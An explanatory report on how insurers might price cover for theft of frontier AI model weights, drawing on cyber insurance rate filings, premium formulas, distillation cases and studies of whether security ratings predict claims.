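# Pricing insurance against the theft of frontier AI model weights from security ratings

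## What is being insured and how a premium works

Cyber insurance covers companies against losses from computer attacks and from failures of their own information systems. An insurer usually starts with a price based on a company's size and sector, then raises or lowers it after assessing how well the company protects itself. Whether this method could price cover for the theft of a frontier AI model is an open question.

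Insurance against weight theft is a practical question for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, filed for a stock market listing in October 2026 and described its models' weights in the filing as high-value targets for state-sponsored espionage and theft, according to Zhou's summary in *The China Clause* (2026). The company also warned investors that one insurer, or even the whole insurance industry, might lack the capacity or expertise to cover a severe AI incident (EconoTimes, *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity*, 2026). That warning concerned AI incidents in general. Trout wrote in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (2026) that OpenAI and Anthropic already cannot buy as much cover as they need. He works for a start-up that underwrites AI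 risk, so he has an interest in the market growing, but his account is consistent with Anthropic's.

### What a thief takes

A frontier AI model consists mostly of billions of numbers called weights. During training, the developer's computers process enormous amounts of text and other data, repeatedly adjusting the weights slightly to improve the model's outputs. A much smaller component, the architecture, specifies how to combine the weights. To answer a user's question, a computer loads the weights and does the arithmetic. Anyone who has the weights, the architecture and enough hardware can run the model and train it further to change how it behaves.

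A stolen copy is valuable because a model costs far more to make than to use. RAND (2024), a US research organisation, described this gap in a study of how to secure weights. Reproducing a frontier model from scratch takes computing power, training data and accumulated know-how, whereas a thief who has the weights needs only the computing power to run them and the architecture, which the thief may be able to work out from the weights. The estimates RAND cited, now only of historical interest, put the cost of training at $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, while running a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). At that price, $78 million would have bought more than 15 trillion tokens of output.

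A stolen copy also runs without the developer's supervision. A developer that serves its model to customers over the internet can refuse dangerous requests, watch for abuse and close accounts, but it can't do any of this with a copy running on someone else's machines.

A thief who steals model weights copies a file, so the developer keeps the original and can serve customers as before. For a stolen car, an insurer first asks what a replacement would cost, but for stolen weights that cost is zero. The developer instead loses exclusivity and control over what the copy does, and neither has a set price. Recovering a stolen hard drive doesn't reliably reverse the loss, because someone may have duplicated the weights first. RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which a model among the most capable of its time leaked irreversibly, citing press reports on a Meta model in 2023 and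 a Mistral model in early 2024.

Weights have some properties that an underwriter (the person at an insurer who assesses and prices a risk) would welcome. They are discrete files, and their size, already terabytes for frontier models in 2024, makes unauthorised copying easier to notice or block. Most people and programs that use a model never need to read the whole file, so a developer can put the weights behind an interface that returns only the model's answers. But customers expect the model to be online at all hours, and RAND pointed out that this limits how far a commercial developer can isolate it. An underwriter can still ask how many copies exist, where each one is stored and who can access it.

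### Know-how and distillation

Those questions make much less sense for a frontier developer's other secrets, such as which training methods work, which ones failed and how to get more out of the same chips. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) examines how a company might protect this kind of knowledge and finds that it generally has no single digital form. It is spread across source code, documents, messages, experimental systems and people's heads, and some of it can leak through a brief conversation or a glance at a screen. The paper identifies 44 ways of attacking it and proposes a separate scale of security levels for it, built around restricting which staff know what.

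The difference between stolen know-how and stolen weights matters considerably for insurance. A rival with stolen weights has a finished model, while one with stolen know-how still has to find the chips and data to build its own. The developer would also struggle to show when the know-how was taken or how much of the rival's success it explains. A policy covering "theft of AI secrets" would set one price for both risks, even though a good score for weight storage is little evidence of whether an engineer might disclose secrets in conversation.

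Distillation is a third way to lose an advantage, and currently by far the most visible. It means training one model, usually a smaller or weaker one, on the outputs of another. Developers routinely distill their own models to make cheaper versions. Competitors can distill a model by sending it large numbers of questions and training on the answers. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributes over 13 million of those exchanges to MiniMax.

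Nobody in that case accessed the weights. The accused companies used the same service as paying customers, in breach of its terms. Distillation is also legal in itself and cannot reproduce everything a leading model can do, according to a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents, carried in AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). It can require little data. In one project in the review, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from an OpenAI model, translated them, and assembled 10,750 examples in two languages to train an Alibaba model further. The line between distillation and theft is still politically contested. US officials told Chinese regulators in July 2026 that some of this data collection could amount to theft of intellectual property, while the Chinese side defended distillation as a standard technique.

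An insurer would have to distinguish weight theft from distillation in the policy wording, because the two happen at very different rates. If every distillation campaign counted as a theft, the record would show thefts every year, and the premium would rise to match. The two also need different defences. Checks on new accounts and analysis of customer traffic work against distillation, which could still copy a model's capabilities through customer access even if the developer had fully secured the weights.

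Distillation offers a hint about how weight thieves might behave. The Information's *Google’s Gemini Becomes Hottest Distillation Target in China After Rivals Crack Down* reports, citing people with direct knowledge, that Chinese developers have been turning to Google's Gemini models for distillation since Anthropic and OpenAI cracked down on the practice. If weight thieves also favor the developers with the weakest defenses, one developer's risk depends partly on its competitors' security, which an assessment of that developer alone would miss.

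### From expected loss to premium

To set a premium, an insurer estimates the probability that the insured event happens to a policyholder in a year (the frequency) and the average cost when it does (the severity), and multiplies the two to get the expected loss. It then adds a loading to cover its expenses, its profit, the capital it must hold for bad years and the chance that its estimates are wrong.

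A real example comes from Romanosky, Ablon and colleagues, in *Content Analysis of Cyber Insurance Policies*, who gathered cyber policies and price schedules that American insurers had filed with state regulators between 2007 and 2017. One insurer sold small businesses cover for a "computer attack". It put the frequency at 0.20% a year and the severity at $49,800:

0.0020 × $49,800 = $99.60

The insurer set its loading at 35%, and this is a share of the final premium, not a mark-up on the expected loss. Of each premium dollar, 35 cents go to the loading and the other 65 cents have to cover the losses. So 65% of the premium must equal $99.60, which gives the general formula:

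premium = expected loss ÷ (1 − loading share)

$99.60 ÷ (1 − 0.35) = $153

Adding 35% to $99.60 would be a mistake, as it gives only $134. Every customer paid the same rate for this cover, whatever its industry or security. Romanosky and colleagues noted that insurers pricing this way took their inputs from industry and academic reports.

Suppose the insurer sells 1,000 of these policies, each with an expected loss of $99.60. It should expect two attacks a year, costing $99,600 in total, and collect about $153,000 in premiums, enough to pay for three average attacks. If attacks strike independently of one another, the chance of four or more in a year is about 14%, and in such a year the insurer loses money even before paying salaries. With 100,000 policies, it should expect 200 attacks and could pay for 307, and the chance of more than 307 is so small that the insurer can ignore it. The formula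 is the same in both cases, but with more policies, a year's actual losses track the expected loss more closely.

There will never be 100,000 frontier developers. Suppose there are ten, each with a 1% yearly chance of theft and a cost of $1 billion per theft (these figures are also invented). The expected loss is $10 million per developer, and with a 35% loading the premium is about $15.4 million. The ten would pay $154 million a year in total. One theft would use up six and a half years of that income, and it could happen in the first month. The insurer would need the rest of the billion on hand from the start, and the investors who supplied it would want a return. Trout makes the general point that volatile losses force insurers to hold larger capital buffers. A 35% loading is reasonable for small businesses facing $49,800 attacks, but it would probably be too low for frontier developers.

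The price in this example is proportional to the frequency of theft. If the chance of theft were 0.1% instead of 1%, the same formula would give $1.5 million, and at 10% it would give $154 million.

### What the policy pays, and who buys it

A policy's limit is the most the insurer will pay, and its retention is the part of a loss that the policyholder pays first. With a retention of $1 million and a limit of $10 million (invented figures), a company that loses $15 million pays the first $1 million, its insurer pays the next $10 million, and the company bears the remaining $4 million. In the market that Romanosky and colleagues described, limits typically ran from $10 million to $25 million and premiums from $10,000 to $25,000. Large companies stacked policies from several insurers into "towers" that provided hundreds of millions of dollars in coverage. The limit and retention both affect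 the premium, because the severity used to calculate it is the average amount the insurer pays, which can be far below the average amount the policyholder loses.

Cyber policies also distinguish between first-party and third-party losses, and the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, uses both in its definition of cyber insurance. A first-party loss is the policyholder's own, such as the bill for investigating a break-in, while a third-party loss is what the policyholder owes to others, such as a settlement with customers whose data was stolen. Insurers often price the two separately. The insurer that charged $153 for computer attacks charged another $227 for network liability, starting from a slightly lower frequency and a higher severity of $86,100. After a theft of weights, the cost of the developer's investigation would be a first-party loss, and a lawsuit from someone harmed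 by a criminal's use of the stolen copy would be a third-party loss.

Buyers' behavior creates two problems for insurers. Adverse selection means that a price set for the average customer attracts riskier-than-average customers. If every frontier developer could buy theft cover for the same price, those with the weakest security would gain the most from it, and the best-protected might not buy it at all. Moral hazard means that people take less care once someone else bears the loss. For example, an insured developer might postpone an expensive upgrade to the systems that guard its weights. A security rating addresses adverse selection if it separates good risks from bad, and moral hazard if the insurer keeps checking security after the sale and adjusts the premium to what it finds.

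Trout accepts that moral hazard is a danger but argues that insurance can still reduce harm where companies took too little care to begin with. In his example, a homeowner who fireproofs a house also protects the neighbours but gets nothing for doing so. An insurer that covers the whole street collects most of the benefit, so it has a reason to push for fireproofing. Much of the harm from a stolen model could likewise fall on people outside the company, so the argument has some force here, but only to the extent that the insurer would have to pay for that harm. A policy that covered only the developer's own costs would give the insurer no such reason to protect outsiders.

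### The two unknowns

Many of the filed cyber policies stopped at a flat rate. Others took account of revenue, industry, limits and retentions, and the more sophisticated ones also of the buyer's security controls, according to the study summary that Schneier (2017), in *Analyzing Cyber Insurance Policies*, reproduced. Where security enters the price, it does so by multiplication:

premium = base rate × rating factor

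The base rate is the starting premium for a class of companies, and the rating factor adjusts it for how a company differs from that class. For example, one filed schedule allowed a factor from 0.80 to 1.20, depending on whether the company had a written security policy and kept it current. If the loading share stays the same, the correct factor is the company's expected loss divided by the average for its class. A company that is half as likely as its peers to be attacked, but would face the same costs from an attack, should get a factor of 0.5.

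To price weight theft this way, an insurer has to know both the base rate for a frontier developer and how much a given security rating should change it. In the illustration above, the base premium was $1.5 million or $154 million depending on a frequency that nobody has established, and a 20% discount for good security is small compared with that uncertainty. If the base rate were well supported but the adjustment for security were arbitrary, the insurer would charge careful and careless developers the wrong amounts relative to each other.

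The base rate for weight theft is uncertain because there are almost no known thefts of frontier weights from which to calculate a frequency or a cost. The factor is also uncertain because RAND's five security levels, the main scale for rating the protection of weights, rank defences by the strongest attacker they are likely to stop. An insurer would still need to know how often such attackers try and how often they succeed.

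## How cyber insurers set a base rate and adjust it

Insurers licensed by a US state generally have to file their prices with its regulator, and the public can read the filings. State laws require that rates be neither excessive nor inadequate, and that differences in price reflect differences in risk. Many cyber filings therefore include a rate schedule, the tables and formulas an underwriter uses to calculate a premium.

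### A premium from a filed schedule

*The County Fair Cyber Loss Distribution* (Woods, Moore and Simpson, 2021) illustrates the method with an imaginary retailer that has $50 million in annual revenue and wants a $1 million limit and a $25,000 retention. The paper's figures come from Hartford Steam Boiler's *HSB Total Cyber Rate and Rule Manual* (2015), which covers companies with revenue of up to $250 million.

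The underwriter starts with a base rate set by the buyer's revenue. There are seven revenue bands, with rates from $1,914 for companies with up to $10 million to $10,622 for those with more than $200 million. The retailer's base rate is $5,225. The underwriter then looks up a factor for each of the buyer's other characteristics. The retailer's $25,000 retention is higher than the standard $10,000, so its factor is 0.95, a small discount. The $1 million limit is standard, so its factor is 1. The industry factor is also 1, which applies to businesses that keep customers' account numbers but not their Social Security numbers.

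$5,225 × 0.95 × 1 × 1 = $4,964

The $5,225 base rate starts just above $50 million in revenue. At exactly $50 million, the base rate is $3,502 and the premium is $3,327, so one more dollar of revenue raises the premium by almost half.

The $4,964 is the base rate for only one part of a cyber policy. That part covers the cost of responding to a breach of personal data, such as paying investigators and lawyers and sending letters to the people affected, plus help for victims of identity theft. Hartford Steam Boiler has separate tables for computer attacks and extortion, for lawsuits over a data breach, and for lawsuits over network security or online content. In the retailer's revenue band, the four base rates add up to about $33,400.

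Price rises with company size, but much more slowly. A company with $250 million in revenue has a base rate 5.5 times that of a company with $10 million, though its revenue is 25 times as large. Romanosky and colleagues presented a schedule from another insurer, which used total assets instead of revenue. That insurer charged $5,000 for companies with up to $100 million in assets and $45,000 for those with $75 billion to $100 billion.

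Industry can matter more than size, and its effect depends on the kind of loss. Hartford Steam Boiler multiplies a hospital's rate by 10.74 for breaches of personal data but by 1 for computer attacks and extortion. For the latter, banks, defence companies and utilities get a factor of 2.17. The insurer that priced by assets used a much narrower range of industry factors for non-financial companies, from 0.85 for accounting firms to 1.20 for healthcare. An underwriter covering weight theft could not simply reuse the factor that technology companies get for data breaches.

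The limit factors depend on how often an insurer expects very large losses. Raising the limit from $1 million to $10 million multiplies the price by 2.26 in the retailer's schedule and by 4.79 in the asset-based one, though the two don't cover exactly the same losses. Woods and colleagues found one insurer that offered a $1 billion limit in 2017 for 56 times the price of a $1 million limit. That ratio makes sense only if most losses are small. If a typical theft of weights cost more than $1 billion, nearly every claim would use up the whole limit, and the larger policy should cost close to 1,000 times as much as the smaller one.

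### Adjusting for security

A California insurer's schedule, which Romanosky and colleagues reproduced in part, sets the security factor of 0.80 to 1.20 mentioned earlier. A company that has a security policy and keeps it current gets a factor of 0.80 to 0.90, a company that meets only one of these conditions gets 0.95 to 1.05, and a company that meets neither gets 1.10 to 1.20. The underwriter picks a number within the range.

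Applying the two extremes to the retailer's base premium of $4,964 gives $3,971 and $5,957. This is an illustration, since the base premium and the security factor come from different insurers. The California schedule has several such factors, including one for contracts with the outside companies that run the policyholder's systems, and the underwriter multiplies them together. If every factor had the same range, they would compound as follows.

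| Number of security factors | Premium if all are 0.80 | Premium if all are 1.20 | Worst price ÷ best price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $3,971 | $5,957 | 1.5 |
| 2 | $3,177 | $7,148 | 2.3 |
| 3 | $2,542 | $8,578 | 3.4 |
| 5 | $1,627 | $12,352 | 7.6 |

An insurer that multiplies the factors assumes that each good answer removes another fifth of the remaining risk. That is doubtful if the answers overlap. A company that keeps its security policy current probably also writes careful contracts with its suppliers, so the insurer may be giving it two discounts for the same good management.

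Hartford Steam Boiler limits the compounding. Its underwriters score 15 characteristics, each with a factor from 0.9 to 1.1. Multiplied together, the factors could range from 0.21 to 4.18, but the insurer keeps the result between 0.35 and 3.5. The retailer could therefore pay from about $1,740 to $17,370. Ten perfect scores are enough to reach the floor, so an eleventh doesn't lower the price further. Some of the 15 characteristics describe the business rather than its defences, such as its complexity and the data it holds. Another is its history of security incidents and losses, which can change the price by only 10% in either direction.

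Discounts for good security may be modest. *The Economics of Cyber Risk Transfer* (Woods, 2019) describes a schedule in which a company had to answer all ten security questions satisfactorily to get 25% off. Woods also asked nine insurers how they assess applicants in the UK. They generally judged a company's security as a whole and could not put a number on any single control. One underwriter said that many technical controls wouldn't necessarily affect the price, and another said they might make an insurer more willing to offer cover. So a filed schedule can understate how much security matters, because it gives no prices for the companies an insurer turns away.

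### Where the base rates came from

Romanosky and colleagues examined 235 filings from New York, Pennsylvania and California, which contained 69 distinct rate schedules. Nineteen used a flat rate, like the $153 policy described earlier, though four of these also sorted customers into hazard groups. Another 11 started from a base rate and adjusted it for standard characteristics such as industry, limit, retention and claims history. The remaining 39, more than half of the schedules, did the same but also asked about security and adjusted the price for it.

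The questionnaires in the filings focused on the amount and kind of sensitive data a company held. They included few questions about its technical systems, and only one questionnaire covered its security budget. That focus suited insurers who mainly expected to pay for breaches of personal data, but an underwriter covering weight theft would need different questions.

Woods and colleagues studied prices rather than methods. They started with 131 filings from California and kept 26 schedules, leaving out flat rates and policies for particular industries. For an imaginary retailer, they calculated the price of every combination of limit and retention that each insurer offered, which gave 6,828 prices. Base premiums for liability cover averaged $7,211 but ranged from $1,196 to $21,084. The policies weren't identical, but the eighteenfold spread suggests that insurers judged the risk very differently.

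In 56 of the 235 filings, insurers explained to the regulator how they had set their prices. Romanosky and colleagues found that few had much data of their own, which helps explain the spread. One insurer estimated the frequency of attacks from two surveys, including a 2011 survey of computer crime, and their severity from a 2003 business review. Another used ten years of claims under fiduciary liability insurance, which covers people who manage money for others, to estimate how losses would grow. A third derived its base rates from its existing rates for professional errors and internet liability. One said it could not use its own claims because it had not had any in three years.

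Several insurers set their rates by looking at their competitors' rates. People in the industry told Romanosky and colleagues that this was common and appropriate. It makes some sense, because if a competitor has sold cover for years without going bankrupt, that suggests its rates aren't far too low. But the competitor may have been lucky, especially if large losses are rare.

Copying also makes the filed prices less reliable for estimating losses. Woods and colleagues treated each insurer's prices as a forecast. For each schedule, they used a computer to find the distribution of losses that would best reproduce the prices, then combined the results. They estimated that the retailer had a 2.3% chance each year of a liability loss between $100,000 and $10 million. They knew this method would overstate losses, because it treated the insurers' expenses and profits as claims. Averaging many forecasts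 also cancels out errors only if the forecasters worked independently. If ten insurers copied an eleventh, all eleven sets of prices together provide little more information than one.

Cyber insurers' early loss ratios, the claims they paid divided by the premiums they earned, varied widely. ISO (2017), which supplies American insurers with estimates of expected losses, reported an overall cyber loss ratio of 54% in data from regulators, but individual insurers' ratios ranged from 0% to 1,524%. Chance explains some of this variation, since a single claim can far exceed the premiums earned by an insurer that has sold only a few policies.

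Cyber insurance is a precedent for selling cover with almost no loss history. Insurers borrowed a starting price, kept the limits low and promised regulators that they would revise their rates as claims came in. An insurer of model weights could also borrow a starting price, but with only a handful of frontier developers as customers, it might wait decades for enough claims to judge whether the price was right.

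### Does location matter?

In the schedules, the base rate depends on a company's size and sector. Location is commonly described as a third factor, but it seems to matter mainly for whether an insurer can sell a policy at all.

None of Hartford Steam Boiler's tables varies by location, though the policyholder must be in a state where the product is approved. The California insurer's premium formula has factors for data, security, governance and claims history, but none for location. Verisk's *ISO Cyber Risk Solutions*, a 2017 brochure from ISO's parent company, also omits location from its list of rating variables. That list includes size, industry, type of company, revenue per employee, limit, retention and ten categories of adjustment.

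More recent filings fit this pattern. The Trust's *Trust Cyber Endorsement Rates* (2026) uses a single table for psychologists' practices in every state except Washington and South Carolina. The price depends on headcount and limit. For a $1 million limit, a practice of one or two people pays $1,175, and one with more than 40 pays $3,325. Timing can also vary by state. PropertyCasualty360's *Circular tracker* (2024) shows that ISO revised its cyber estimates for many states together but introduced them in Alaska and Pennsylvania on different dates.

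Location matters far more in pricing hurricane or earthquake insurance than cyber insurance. An insurer can charge more on an exposed coast and spread its risk by selling policies elsewhere. One underwriter told Woods that cyber risk had no equivalent, because attacks aren't confined to one place. However, this evidence mostly compares American states, so it is of little help in deciding whether insurers should charge different prices in different countries.

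### What better data has changed

Insurers now have much more experience to draw on. *Cyber Insurance Losses Rise As Prices Keep Falling, NAIC Report Shows* (Hinton, 2026) reports that US insurers received 56,323 cyber claims in 2025, more than six times as many as in 2017. With 5.84 million policies in force, that is roughly one claim per hundred policies, although many of these are probably small additions to other business insurance. The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), which represents state regulators, compiled the figures from the claims and premium data it collects from insurers every year.

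Insurers can also buy estimates based on losses across the whole market. ISO built its 2017 frequency model on 1.7 million organisations and its severity model on $2.5 billion of losses. Verisk's *ISO launches cyber insurance program with enhanced rating and coverage options* (2017) advertised 17 rating variables, more than three times the usual number at the time. An insurer can add its own loading to these estimates of expected loss, so a newcomer no longer has to guess or copy a competitor, but nobody could assemble a similar pool of data for thefts of frontier weights.

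Some insurers also collect their own technical data about applicants. In *Cyber insurance and Data*, Peterson explains how the cyber insurer Coalition built its schedule for Florida. The company combined revenue and industry with information from its own data collection system, and supplemented its policyholders' losses with losses from outside sources. It then fitted a statistical model to estimate how each characteristic changes the size of a claim. It dropped variables that explained too little or whose connection to risk its security staff doubted.

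The model produces a whole range of possible losses for each company, with a probability for each size, instead of a single average. From this the insurer can calculate what it would pay on an average claim. If t is the size of the loss, f(t) its probability density, d the retention and l the limit, then:

average payment = ∫ (t − d) f(t) dt, from d to d + l, plus l × the probability that t exceeds d + l

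The integral covers losses that exceed the retention but don't exhaust the limit, and the last term covers losses that exhaust it. An insurer can use this formula to calculate the effect of a higher limit or retention for each company, instead of using the same table for everyone. But the result is accurate only if the estimate of f(t) is accurate.

Carrier Management reported in 2026 that underwriters were also moving towards actively monitoring policyholders after the sale, because AI has shortened the time between the discovery of a software flaw and its use in attacks. An annual questionnaire can go out of date within weeks. But more data about defences doesn't necessarily show how much each one reduces risk. *The State of Cybersecurity and Opportunities for Cyber Insurance* (Romanosky, 2022) argued that insurers still did not know which controls reduced risk most, and suggested that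 they combine application forms with claims records to find out.

Insurers use catastrophe models to deal with accumulation, the danger that one event hits many policyholders at once. A model simulates events such as the failure of a large cloud provider and adds up the claims from the policyholders affected. The insurer can then estimate how much capital it needs for a very bad year, which affects the loading in every premium. To run these simulations, it has to know which suppliers its customers share. Coalition's *Cyber insurance pricing shouldn't be a secret* says the company asks who hosts each customer's cloud storage and how many customers would lose email if Microsoft 365 failed.

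Investors still seem wary of these models. Insurers can pass on catastrophe risk by selling securities whose buyers lose money if certain insured losses occur. *Cyber-Insurance Growth Brings Rising Underwriting Risks* (2026) reports that cyber accounts for only about 1.4% of one $63 billion market for such securities, or less than $1 billion, and that the rating agency Fitch attributes this small share to the difficulty of modelling the risk.

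Competition still affects cyber prices, even though insurers have better data. PropertyCasualty360's *The state of the cyber insurance market in 2025* (2025) recounts that ransomware losses in 2019 and 2020 led insurers to raise their rates sharply. More recently, Hinton reports that the industry's loss ratio rose from 48.7% in 2024 to 53% in 2025, yet American cyber rates fell for the eighth quarter in a row at the start of 2026. Rates were still falling in September, though Snape (2026), in *Cyber rates keep falling*, thought they might be close to their floor. A premium for weight theft based on today's cyber prices would also reflect this competition.

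### How insurers price large companies

A frontier developer with billions of dollars in revenue would be far above the top band of the retailer's schedule. Most of the schedules that Woods and colleagues studied gave rates for larger organisations only on request. Large buyers can also turn to surplus lines insurers, which operate under looser state rules and don't have to file their rates in the same way. They now collect nearly two-thirds of American cyber premiums, according to figures from the rating agency AM Best in Insurance Journal's *US Cyber Insurance Market Sees Flat Premium* (2026).

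Quoting for filed and surplus lines products can differ even within one insurer. Cowbell, which insures businesses with up to $1 billion in revenue, gives instant quotes for its filed products, one of them after as few as four questions. For its surplus lines product, applicants answer 11 questions and an underwriter has to approve the quote.

Insurers question the largest companies directly. Woods found that when a company buys a very high limit from several insurers at once, its staff present their security to all the underwriters on one call and answer questions from each. Some underwriters see only the form that the lead insurer used, and others may see no form at all. Five of the nine insurers said that calls gave them a sense of a company's "security culture". One insurer asked for the CV of the head of security, reasoning that anyone insuring a single plane would want to see the pilot's.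 Only one of the nine regularly audited companies on site.

A frontier developer would probably go through a similar process, and underwriters could ask about its weights in as much detail as they liked. But there would be no public schedule showing how much a good answer would lower the premium.

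## Whether security assessments predict cyber losses

An insurer can justify a discount for good security only if the companies it rates well later lose less than the ones it rates badly. It doesn't have to know why they lose less. If companies that rehearse for an attack make fewer claims, the insurer can charge them less, even if rehearsing doesn't itself reduce losses and is only a habit of well-run companies. But a discount can make rehearsing a less reliable predictor, because badly run companies may start doing it just to get the lower price. The insurer also has to compare companies of similar size, because large companies tend to have more claims and more security staff, and ignoring size can make a useful defence look worthless.

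No authority collects evidence on security measures and ranks them by how well they work, according to a 2024 review by Woods and Seymour, quoted in Gallagher Re's *Scanning the Horizon* (2024). Insurance brokers, who hold claims records from many insurers, have partly filled the gap. But they also sell advice on security or on choosing customers, so they benefit if the assessments turn out to work.

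### Questionnaires matched to claims

Marsh McLennan, which owns the broker Marsh, has clients answer hundreds of questions about their security. Its paper *Using data to prioritize cybersecurity investments* matched the answers to American claims from November 2020 to November 2021, and to incidents that clients reported to their insurers but that caused no insured loss. For each security measure, it divided the probability of a claim or such an incident at companies without the measure by the probability at companies with it. The highest ratio, 5.58, was for automated hardening tools, which enforce secure settings on a company's computers.

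The ratio doesn't translate directly into a discount. A rating factor compares a company with the average for its class, and that average depends on how many companies already have the measure. If r is the ratio, s is the share of companies with the measure, and events cost the same on average in both groups, then:

factor with the measure = 1 ÷ (s + (1 − s) × r)

factor without the measure = r ÷ (s + (1 − s) × r)

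The table applies these formulas to five of the measures.

| Measure | Ratio | Companies with it | Factor with it | Factor without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic hardening | 5.58 | 96% | 0.85 | 4.72 |
| Central control of administrator rights on desktops | 2.92 | 35% | 0.44 | 1.30 |
| Advanced security software on laptops and other devices | 2.23 | 82% | 0.82 | 1.83 |
| Fixing high-severity flaws within a week | 2.19 | 24% | 0.53 | 1.15 |
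| Yearly phishing tests for staff | 1.76 | 89% | 0.92 | 1.62 |

Hardening earns a discount of only 15% because nearly every company does it. Fixing flaws quickly has a much lower ratio but earns a discount of almost 50%. Multiplying the five factors would give a company with all the measures an 85% discount, but Marsh McLennan tested each measure separately and warned against combining the ratios, because companies that have one measure tend to have others.

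The ratio of 5.58 also depends on the few companies without hardening. Suppose 5% of a hypothetical sample of 1,000 companies have an event each year. Only 40 of the 1,000 would lack hardening, and about nine of those 40 would have an event. If only five did, the ratio would be about 3.

Some of the results are hard to explain as effects of the measures themselves. Fixing critical flaws within a week had a ratio of 1.57, lower than the 2.19 for flaws one step less severe. Perhaps companies that fix even the lesser flaws quickly are unusually well run. Multifactor login, which requires a code or device as well as a password, had even lower ratios. Requiring it for remote logins had a ratio of 1.25. Requiring it for administrators had a ratio of 0.85, meaning that companies that did so had more events than those that didn't. Companies that answered yes to all three questions about multifactor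 login had a higher ratio, 1.44. Marsh McLennan concluded that the measure has a strong effect only when a company uses it everywhere. But requiring it for administrators shouldn't lead to more events, so company size or chance may have affected that result.

A more recent analysis found smaller effects. Marsh's *Incident response planning emerges as a key cybersecurity control* (2025) reports that companies that regularly rehearse their response to a breach are 13% less likely to have a serious cyber event. Each additional 25% of laptops and workstations with software that detects and responds to attacks is associated with a 10% lower chance of a breach. If these reductions compound, the chance is about a third lower with full coverage than with none (0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66). Phishing-resistant multifactor login is associated with a 9% lower chance of a breach than ordinary multifactor login.

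The 2025 analysis covered thousands of organisations, almost all of which had some form of multifactor login, so having it no longer distinguished them much (Help Net Security's *Cybersecurity signals* (2025)). An insurer that makes a measure compulsory may reduce its losses but can then no longer use that measure to set prices.

### Scores from outside the company

A rating firm can assess a company without asking it anything, by scanning its internet-facing systems for signs of neglect such as outdated software, badly configured email or connections left open to the public. Georgiou, Pocock and Poynter of Gallagher Re, a broker that helps insurers buy insurance for themselves, reported in *External Scanning for Insurance* (2022) that 31 of 33 insurers used such scans and 23 used them to select customers. They found that rating firms gave the same company inconsistent scores. Only a few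 of the scores improved their predictions, and many were closely correlated with one another.

Gallagher Re's much larger 2024 study compared scores from the rating firm Bitsight with more than 1,000 claims, in a dataset of over 62,000 companies in 67 countries. The fifth of companies with the worst scores were 3.17 times as likely to claim as the fifth with the best. When the ranking also took account of revenue, industry, country and policy limit, the worst fifth were 6.93 times as likely to claim as the best. Pocock and Poynter, in *How broadening our use of cybersecurity data can help insurers*, describe the comparison as using security controls at the point of underwriting. The timing matters because a break-in can lower a company's score, so a score taken afterwards could seem to have predicted the break-in.

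The scores identified the worst companies well but did little to distinguish among the other 80%. Companies with excellent visible security did not make materially fewer claims than companies with good security. Gallagher Re estimated that excluding the worst fifth would have lowered insurers' loss ratio by about 16%. If that fifth paid a fifth of the premiums, its losses per premium dollar were about 65% above average, and everyone else's were 16% below. These figures support a large surcharge for the worst companies and one modest discount for the rest, but not a price that falls steadily as the score improves. Frontier developers would presumably all be outside the worst fifth.

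Revenue was still the strongest predictor of claims, followed by the number of internet addresses a company had. Country came third, so location may matter more than the American price schedules suggest. Companies that Bitsight's staff had partly researched by hand were more likely to claim, whatever their revenue. The reason is unclear, but it seems unlikely that the research made them less secure.

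The study probably understates how well scans predict claims, because insurers had already turned away some of the worst applicants, and companies without insurance can't make claims. However, Gallagher Re has a commercial interest in the findings because it sells insurers a tool based on this research. Bitsight supplied the scores but had no access to the claims data.

Other studies give less detail. Marsh McLennan's *Make better cybersecurity decisions with trusted data analytics* compared thousands of organisations that had suffered incidents with others that had not, and found a statistically significant correlation between incidents and Bitsight's data, though even a weak correlation can be significant in a sample that large. According to Insurance Business' *Cyber risk tools provide key insights, but limitations remain*, Lockton Re, another reinsurance broker, examined four scanning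 tools and concluded that they were useful only alongside other methods.

Scans have a more basic limitation for weight theft. They might find a neglected web server at a frontier developer, but they can't show how many employees can copy the weights.

### The gap between the best and worst insurers

If careful assessment works, insurers that do it well should have lower loss ratios, meaning they pay out less for each dollar of premium. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, argue that they do. They ranked the 20 largest US cyber insurance groups by loss ratio in each year from 2018 to 2024. The best quarter of insurers averaged 29% below the market. The gap between the best and worst quarters was 53 percentage points in 2019 and 74 points in 2020, during a surge in ransomware. The worst quarter's average peaked at 101%, including the cost of legal defence.

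Trout and colleagues think the wider gap in 2020 shows that stricter underwriting and help with security led to fewer and smaller claims. Trout and several of his co-authors work for companies that sell or broker insurance. Their explanation is plausible, but at least four other things could produce the same pattern.

The first is chance, because they sorted the insurers by the outcome they wanted to explain. Suppose 20 equally skilled insurers have loss ratios that vary randomly around the same average, following a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 20 points (an invented figure). The best five will average about 24 points below the mean and the worst five about 24 points above it, a gap of almost 50 points with no difference in skill. This much random variation is believable for an insurer with a few hundred claims of very uneven size, but less so for one with thousands.

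The gap would also grow in a bad year even if no insurer's relative performance changed. If every insurer's loss ratio rose by 40%, a gap of 53 points would become 74.

An insurer's loss ratio also depends on its prices, and halves if it charges the same customers twice as much. Trout and colleagues note that the gap narrowed once insurers had raised their premiums, though they doubt that pricing explains all of it. Finally, insurers have different customers, and one that covers many hospitals may have a high loss ratio in a year when criminals concentrate on hospitals, however well it assesses each one.

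A better test would follow the same insurers over several years and compare their claims from similar customers. If the same few insurers had fewer claims per customer year after year, skill would be a much more convincing explanation.

### When applicants get the answers wrong

Insurers often rely on what applicants tell them. *Post-Incident Audits on Cyber Insurance Discounts* (Panda, Woods and colleagues, 2019) reports that eight of nine UK underwriters used forms that applicants filled in themselves. Trout and colleagues say that policyholders often answer such forms incorrectly, either because they misunderstand the questions or because they lie.

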